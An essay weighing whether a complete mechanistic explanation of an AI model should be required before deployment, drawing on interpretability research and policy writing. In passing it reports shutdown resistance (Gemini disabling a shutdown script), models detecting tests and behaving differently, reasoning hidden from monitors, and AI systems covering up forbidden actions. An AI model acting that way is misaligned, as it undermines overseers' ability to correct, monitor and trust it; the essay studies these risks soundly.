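Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, including Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims, and Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. The assessors will have access to some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, which Mowshowitz points out is less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research plans to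 publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess.

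## Whether full explanation should be a condition of deployment

A rule that required a complete mechanistic explanation before deployment would, for now, ban all large language models. Some people might accept the ban because they think no other evidence can rule out a serious hidden danger. Opponents of the rule point out that people already rely on drugs, colleagues and machines they cannot fully explain. Some opponents also doubt that an explanation short enough to understand could cover the cases that matter most.

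### Dangers that tests can miss

The main argument for the rule has three premises:

1. If a system's failure could be catastrophic, its developer should show that it has no dangerous fault before deploying it.
2. Tests cannot show this, because they miss rare inputs, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.
3. Only a full explanation of the system can show it.

It follows that developers should not deploy such a system without a full explanation.

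AI systems usually can't be tested on every possible input. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, forms. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety therefore requires understanding how a whole system is organised, because only this lets people anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations. They find most existing methods of explanation too narrow. For example, one method estimates which features of an input most influenced a single decision, and another identifies what change to a rejected loan application would have led to approval, but neither predicts what the system will do with a new kind of input.

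Their main example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP could mistake an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner would be dangerous.

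The CLIP case is good evidence for looking inside networks, but it does not support requiring a full explanation before deployment. The researchers explained the mistake by understanding one group of neurons, while most of CLIP remained unexplained. Kästner and Crook themselves treat mechanistic research as a complement to testing, and they accept that systems in low-stakes settings need less explanation.

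The best reply to the argument is that even a full explanation may not rule out a danger, contrary to the third premise. The explanation would also have to be correct. Researchers check explanations by experimenting on a limited number of prompts, so the explanation may also be wrong about a rare case that the tests miss. In an interview with Neel Nanda in July 2025, Robert Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90 per cent of a model, deception could lie in the other 10 per cent, or in the last 1 per cent. Nanda did not think people should expect any field of safety research to provide certainty about this. He favours several layers of imperfect safeguards, each of which may catch what the others miss.

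The first premise is also stricter than the standard for other technologies. Aircraft makers show that the risk of a crash is low enough, not that their aircraft have no dangerous fault. A supporter of the rule could answer that a crash kills hundreds of people, whereas an AI system that escaped human control might do irreversible harm to everyone. That is a good reason to demand a very low risk. But if neither tests nor explanations can yet show that the risk is that low, the developer should limit what the system can do or not deploy it.

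### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed that developers use models people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of a complex model can never match it exactly, because an exact match could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 per cent. She added that, for many high-stakes decisions, a model people can read is about as accurate as one they cannot.

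One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers found that a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Readable rules can still be unfair, but a defendant's lawyer can see that these use sex and age, and can object.

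Readable models work well when the data are a table with meaningful columns, but nobody has built one that can hold a conversation or write software as well as a large language model. The sparse models that Leo Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI are the closest attempt, and they need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability.

Rudin's proposed rule allows for this, since it would forbid an unreadable model only where a readable one performs equally well. A company could still sell a language model that writes software, but a court could not use an unreadable model to predict arrests if a short list of rules predicted them equally well. This condition requires far less than a full explanation, and developers could meet it now.

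### What Amodei asked for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He expected AI systems to become central to the economy and national security and to act with great autonomy, so he considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

In the essay, Amodei asks for less than a full explanation. His long-term aim was the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but the goal he set for Anthropic was that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also thought it was too early for governments to require such scans by law, because it was not clear what a law should require companies to do.

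Detecting most problems does not require explaining everything. A radiologist can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain produces speech. But a method that detects most problems will miss some, so even if Anthropic reached its goal of detecting most problems, it could not show that a model had no dangerous fault.

Amodei's later proposals for legislation are consistent with the essay. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Mathur reports that Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to control the pace of development. Regulators could block a model if they judged its risks unacceptable, but these proposals do not require a full explanation of the model.

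Amodei also called the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented" in the history of technology. Hyperdimensional disputes this, noting that people used steam engines long before they understood the physics. The comparison is only partly right. The engineers who built steam engines lacked a general theory of heat and work, but they had designed every valve and knew what it was for. Developers don't know what most parts of a trained network are for. Drugs such as lithium are a closer precedent, because doctors prescribe them without fully knowing how they work.

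### The comparison with medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used medicine to argue against demanding explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument can be put like this:

1. Doctors are right to use some treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, because careful studies show that they work.
2. Plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors.
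3. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, demonstrated accuracy is a better reason for reliance than an explanation.

An accurate AI system for diagnosis should therefore not have to be explained before doctors can use it. The heart drugs in the CAST trial are strong evidence for the second premise, because they worked as their designers expected but still killed patients. London also wanted regulators to approve such systems only for the tasks on which developers had tested them. Thalidomide, an effective sedative that harmed unborn children, shows the need for that restriction.

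One could reply that trials reveal more about drugs than tests reveal about AI models. Researchers running a drug trial often hide from patients and doctors who is taking the drug, but the drug itself cannot detect the trial. AI models can sometimes recognize a test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in some scenarios when researchers weakened that recognition.

Models also change much faster than drugs. An aspirin tablet contains the same active molecule as in 1899, so a century of evidence still applies to it. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, and results from an old model are only indirect evidence about a new one. If a developer watched a model for ten months before releasing it, about as long as the CAST researchers followed their patients, it would often have trained the model's successor by then.

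London's restriction is also hard to apply to a general assistant. A hospital can approve a network for finding tumours on chest scans and forbid other uses. But people use a single language model for legal advice, programming and conversation, and no trial could cover all the ways they combine these.

In other respects, though, AI researchers can run far better experiments than doctors. The effect of a drug on one patient is:

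effect = outcome with the drug − outcome without the drug

Doctors can observe only one of these outcomes, because a patient can't take the drug and not take it at the same time. They have to compare groups of patients, and CAST needed about 1,500 people. A neural network produces the same output whenever the input, the weights and any random numbers are the same, so a researcher can observe both outcomes by running it, changing one thing and running it again, and can attribute any difference to that change.

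Researchers can do this inside the network too. Nanda describes asking a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asking the same question about the baseball player Babe Ruth. A researcher can copy the activations of one part of the model from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries information about the sport. Neuroscientists cannot rerun a human brain under identical conditions with one group of cells altered.

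Researchers can sometimes find the cause of a model's behaviour without examining its internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because shutting down would prevent it from finishing the maths problems it had to solve. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

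These advantages have limits. A model that recognises a test will usually recognise it again when rerun, and an experiment on one prompt may reveal little about others. Researchers can also misunderstand what they have altered. In one well-known experiment, they edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, the model then gave directions to Rome. Later work suggested that the edit had overridden the original fact without replacing it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome".

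Nanda thinks attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge often have the same flaw. A developer might believe it had removed information about biological weapons and publish the model's weights, when it had only suppressed the information. Someone with full control of the model could recover it fairly easily.

Medicine therefore supports London's claim that people can reasonably act without knowing a mechanism, but it does not show that a good score on safety tests deserves as much confidence as a good clinical trial.

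### Trust in a reliable process

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma, in *Who is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), argued more generally that trust does not require an explanation. They held that people are justified in trusting a result if the process that produced it is reliable. People can establish reliability without seeing how the process works, by checking that the software meets its specification, testing whether its results hold up under different conditions, examining its past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. They added that a reliable result does not settle what a doctor should do, since treatment also involves ethical judgement.

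Max Shen's paper *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further. It treats trust as a prediction about whether a system will do a specified job:

trustworthiness = P(success at the job | evidence about the system's behaviour)

Shen argues that being able to run a system at will is necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, while understanding its internals is neither. Doctors trust ECG machines without knowing how they work. People with new pacemakers check their pulse by hand at first, but gradually stop as they gain confidence.

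These examples are less like AI than they seem. A doctor may not know how the heart monitor works, but its engineers do, and they can say when it is likely to fail. No one understands a large neural network that well. Its developers can also run it on any input, but they may not have run it on every input that matters.

Shen's formula also requires someone to say what counts as success. This is feasible for a program that reads heart recordings, but "do nothing harmful" is much vaguer. Shen accepts that interpretability can help when people have not fully specified what they want, and that it can reduce the data they need. Both points apply to general assistants, so Shen's position gives their developers some reason to seek internal evidence, even though it makes such evidence unnecessary for simple tools.

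### Whether people face a lower standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that demanding a mechanistic explanation of an AI system's decisions would be a double standard. Nobody can give such an explanation of a judge's decision, and people accept the judge's stated reasons without asking which neurons produced them. If stated reasons are enough for decisions that can send someone to prison, an AI system should only have to give reasons of the same kind.

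People often cannot explain even simple choices. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), give the example of a driver who chose one parking space over the one beside it. Sometimes there is an obvious reason, such as shade from a tree, but often the driver could not say why, because many small influences affected the choice unnoticed.

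The argument works against requiring full explanation only because a decision is important. It is weaker against someone who thinks that AI systems are riskier than people or harder to judge. People have long experience of how other people fail. Judges and doctors also answer to appeal courts and professional bodies, and can lose their jobs. A biased manager affects one department, while thousands of companies may use the same biased model and all make the same mistake.

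An AI system's stated reasons may also be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Nanda describes a study in which models sometimes answered that magnesium had a larger atomic number than aluminium, and then, when the question was reversed, that aluminium had the larger one. Each time, the model gave plausible reasoning for its answer and did not mention that the order of the question had influenced it. People invent reasons too, so this does not completely separate AI from humans, but a developer still needs some other check on the reasons a model gives.

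Holding machines to a higher standard than people can be sensible even when the risks are equal. Researchers can copy a network and experiment on it without hurting anyone, which they can't do with a judge's brain. If an inspection takes little effort and might reveal a serious fault, a developer has good reason to do it, even if no one could inspect a person the same way. This reasoning supports requiring some internal evidence, but not a complete explanation.

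### Whether short explanations lose the important cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott do not think researchers will ever explain large models mechanistically in a form that people can use. They compare neural networks with the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. Their argument against relying on mechanistic explanations is roughly this:

1. To be useful to people, an explanation has to be short.
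2. A short explanation of a complex network keeps the general patterns and loses the exceptions.
3. Dangerous failures often occur in exceptional cases.

A usable explanation will tend to miss the failures that matter most for safety. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, roughly a billion times more than a paragraph, which takes up about a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, the model would not have needed to be so large.

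They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one narrow task. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, those components explained the model's performance less well.

This objection is serious, but its first premise is too strong. No engineer can hold the whole design of an airliner in mind. Different teams understand different parts, and computers check how the parts fit together. An explanation of a network could also be long, with software or other AI systems checking most of it. A short explanation can also cover every case. The trigonometric account of the network that does clock arithmetic is a few lines long and applies to every pair of numbers. However, refusing dangerous requests probably does not follow such a neat rule.

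Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down by studying patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty. They report using this approach to make models more honest and harder to attack. But a single measure of honesty is a very short summary of a huge network, so it could miss exceptions, and tests miss them too. This is a reason not to rely on any one kind of evidence where a rare failure would be catastrophic.

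Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". That claim no longer holds, because four months later Anthropic's researchers used evidence from inside Sonnet 4.5 to show that its perfect test score was misleading. But the researchers' method was closer to the top-down approach than to a full account of circuits, so their result does not show that Hendrycks and Hiscott were wrong about mechanistic explanation.

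### Two laboratories change their aims

Two of the leading groups in mechanistic interpretability have since stopped treating complete explanation as their main goal. One of them, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, announced the change on 1 December 2025. The team now works on problems it considers directly important for preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It uses whatever method works, including reading a model's output.

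Nanda and colleagues gave several reasons. Near-complete explanations of networks still seemed far out of reach, but partial ones had already proved useful. Powerful AI might arrive fairly soon. Current models had also begun to misbehave in ways that had previously been hypothetical, which gave researchers more real problems to study.

The team also regretted how it had measured progress. It had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders. A smaller error was clearly better, but nobody knew how small it had to be for the autoencoder to be useful. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes similar disappointment across the field. For example, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

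DeepMind's team now tests its methods on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. If the goal is to catch deceptive models, a proxy task might be to detect lies in a set of conversations. Nanda and colleagues warn that a method can do well on a proxy without serving the goal. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a poorly chosen set of conversations and still miss real deception.

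Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its output and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they apply their training to new situations.

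Lindsey's main reasons are that evidence from inside models is increasingly needed. Developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

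These announcements are evidence of what experienced researchers think is achievable in the next few years. They do not show that a complete explanation is impossible, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot rule one out. Both teams work for companies that release new models every few months, which gives them a reason to prefer results they can use soon.

Together, the two announcements suggest a case for requiring partial explanations. Evidence from inside models has revealed problems that ordinary tests missed, and nobody expects a complete explanation soon. A regulator could therefore ask developers to investigate specified dangers inside a model and report what they find, without waiting for a full explanation of the model.

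### The case for still seeking a complete explanation

Leo Gao replied to DeepMind's announcement within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He argued that a mechanistic account can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He compared this with fixing a program. A programmer can print out a few values at a time and guess at the fault, but a debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs, may quickly reveal that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

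Gao also expected real understanding to remain useful when the technology changes. A developer who knows only that a safety method works on today's models has little idea whether it will work on the next ones. If developers know why it works, they may be able to see in advance that the next model lacks something the method needs. Gao pointed to researchers' progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including his own group's work on sparse models. Later evidence from Nick Cammarata that single neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought is some further reason for optimism about this research.

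Some critics worry that DeepMind's approach will push understanding aside. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers who study internals do extra work to understand a model, but must then compete on task scores with simpler methods that do not attempt this. The research that scores well will survive, even if it explains little. The essay says that natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in English, fail by both standards. Researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the system may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal.

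One commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected more broadly that people who make major discoveries can rarely say in advance what use those discoveries will be. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone limited themselves to ideas that would prove useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

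Nanda and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They think some researchers should keep doing basic science out of curiosity, but too many already prefer it. They also point out that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. In the audit of Anthropic's model with a planted objective, for example, success depended on discovering something true about the model. The essay's concern is still reasonable for tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where a simple probe can perform best without explaining anything.

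This dispute is mostly about how to divide researchers' time. Gao's argument is a good reason to keep working towards complete explanations, but he did not claim that they would be ready before companies deploy their next models. His argument therefore gives little support to requiring complete explanations before release now.

A legal requirement for full explanation might speed up the research by leading AI companies to spend far more on interpretability. Car manufacturers faced a similar requirement in 1970, when the United States set exhaust limits they could not yet meet, and within a few years most new American cars had catalytic converters. But regulators could measure exhaust with instruments, whereas they have no agreed test of whether an explanation of a large neural network is complete. A company under pressure to release a model might therefore produce an explanation that only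 looked complete.
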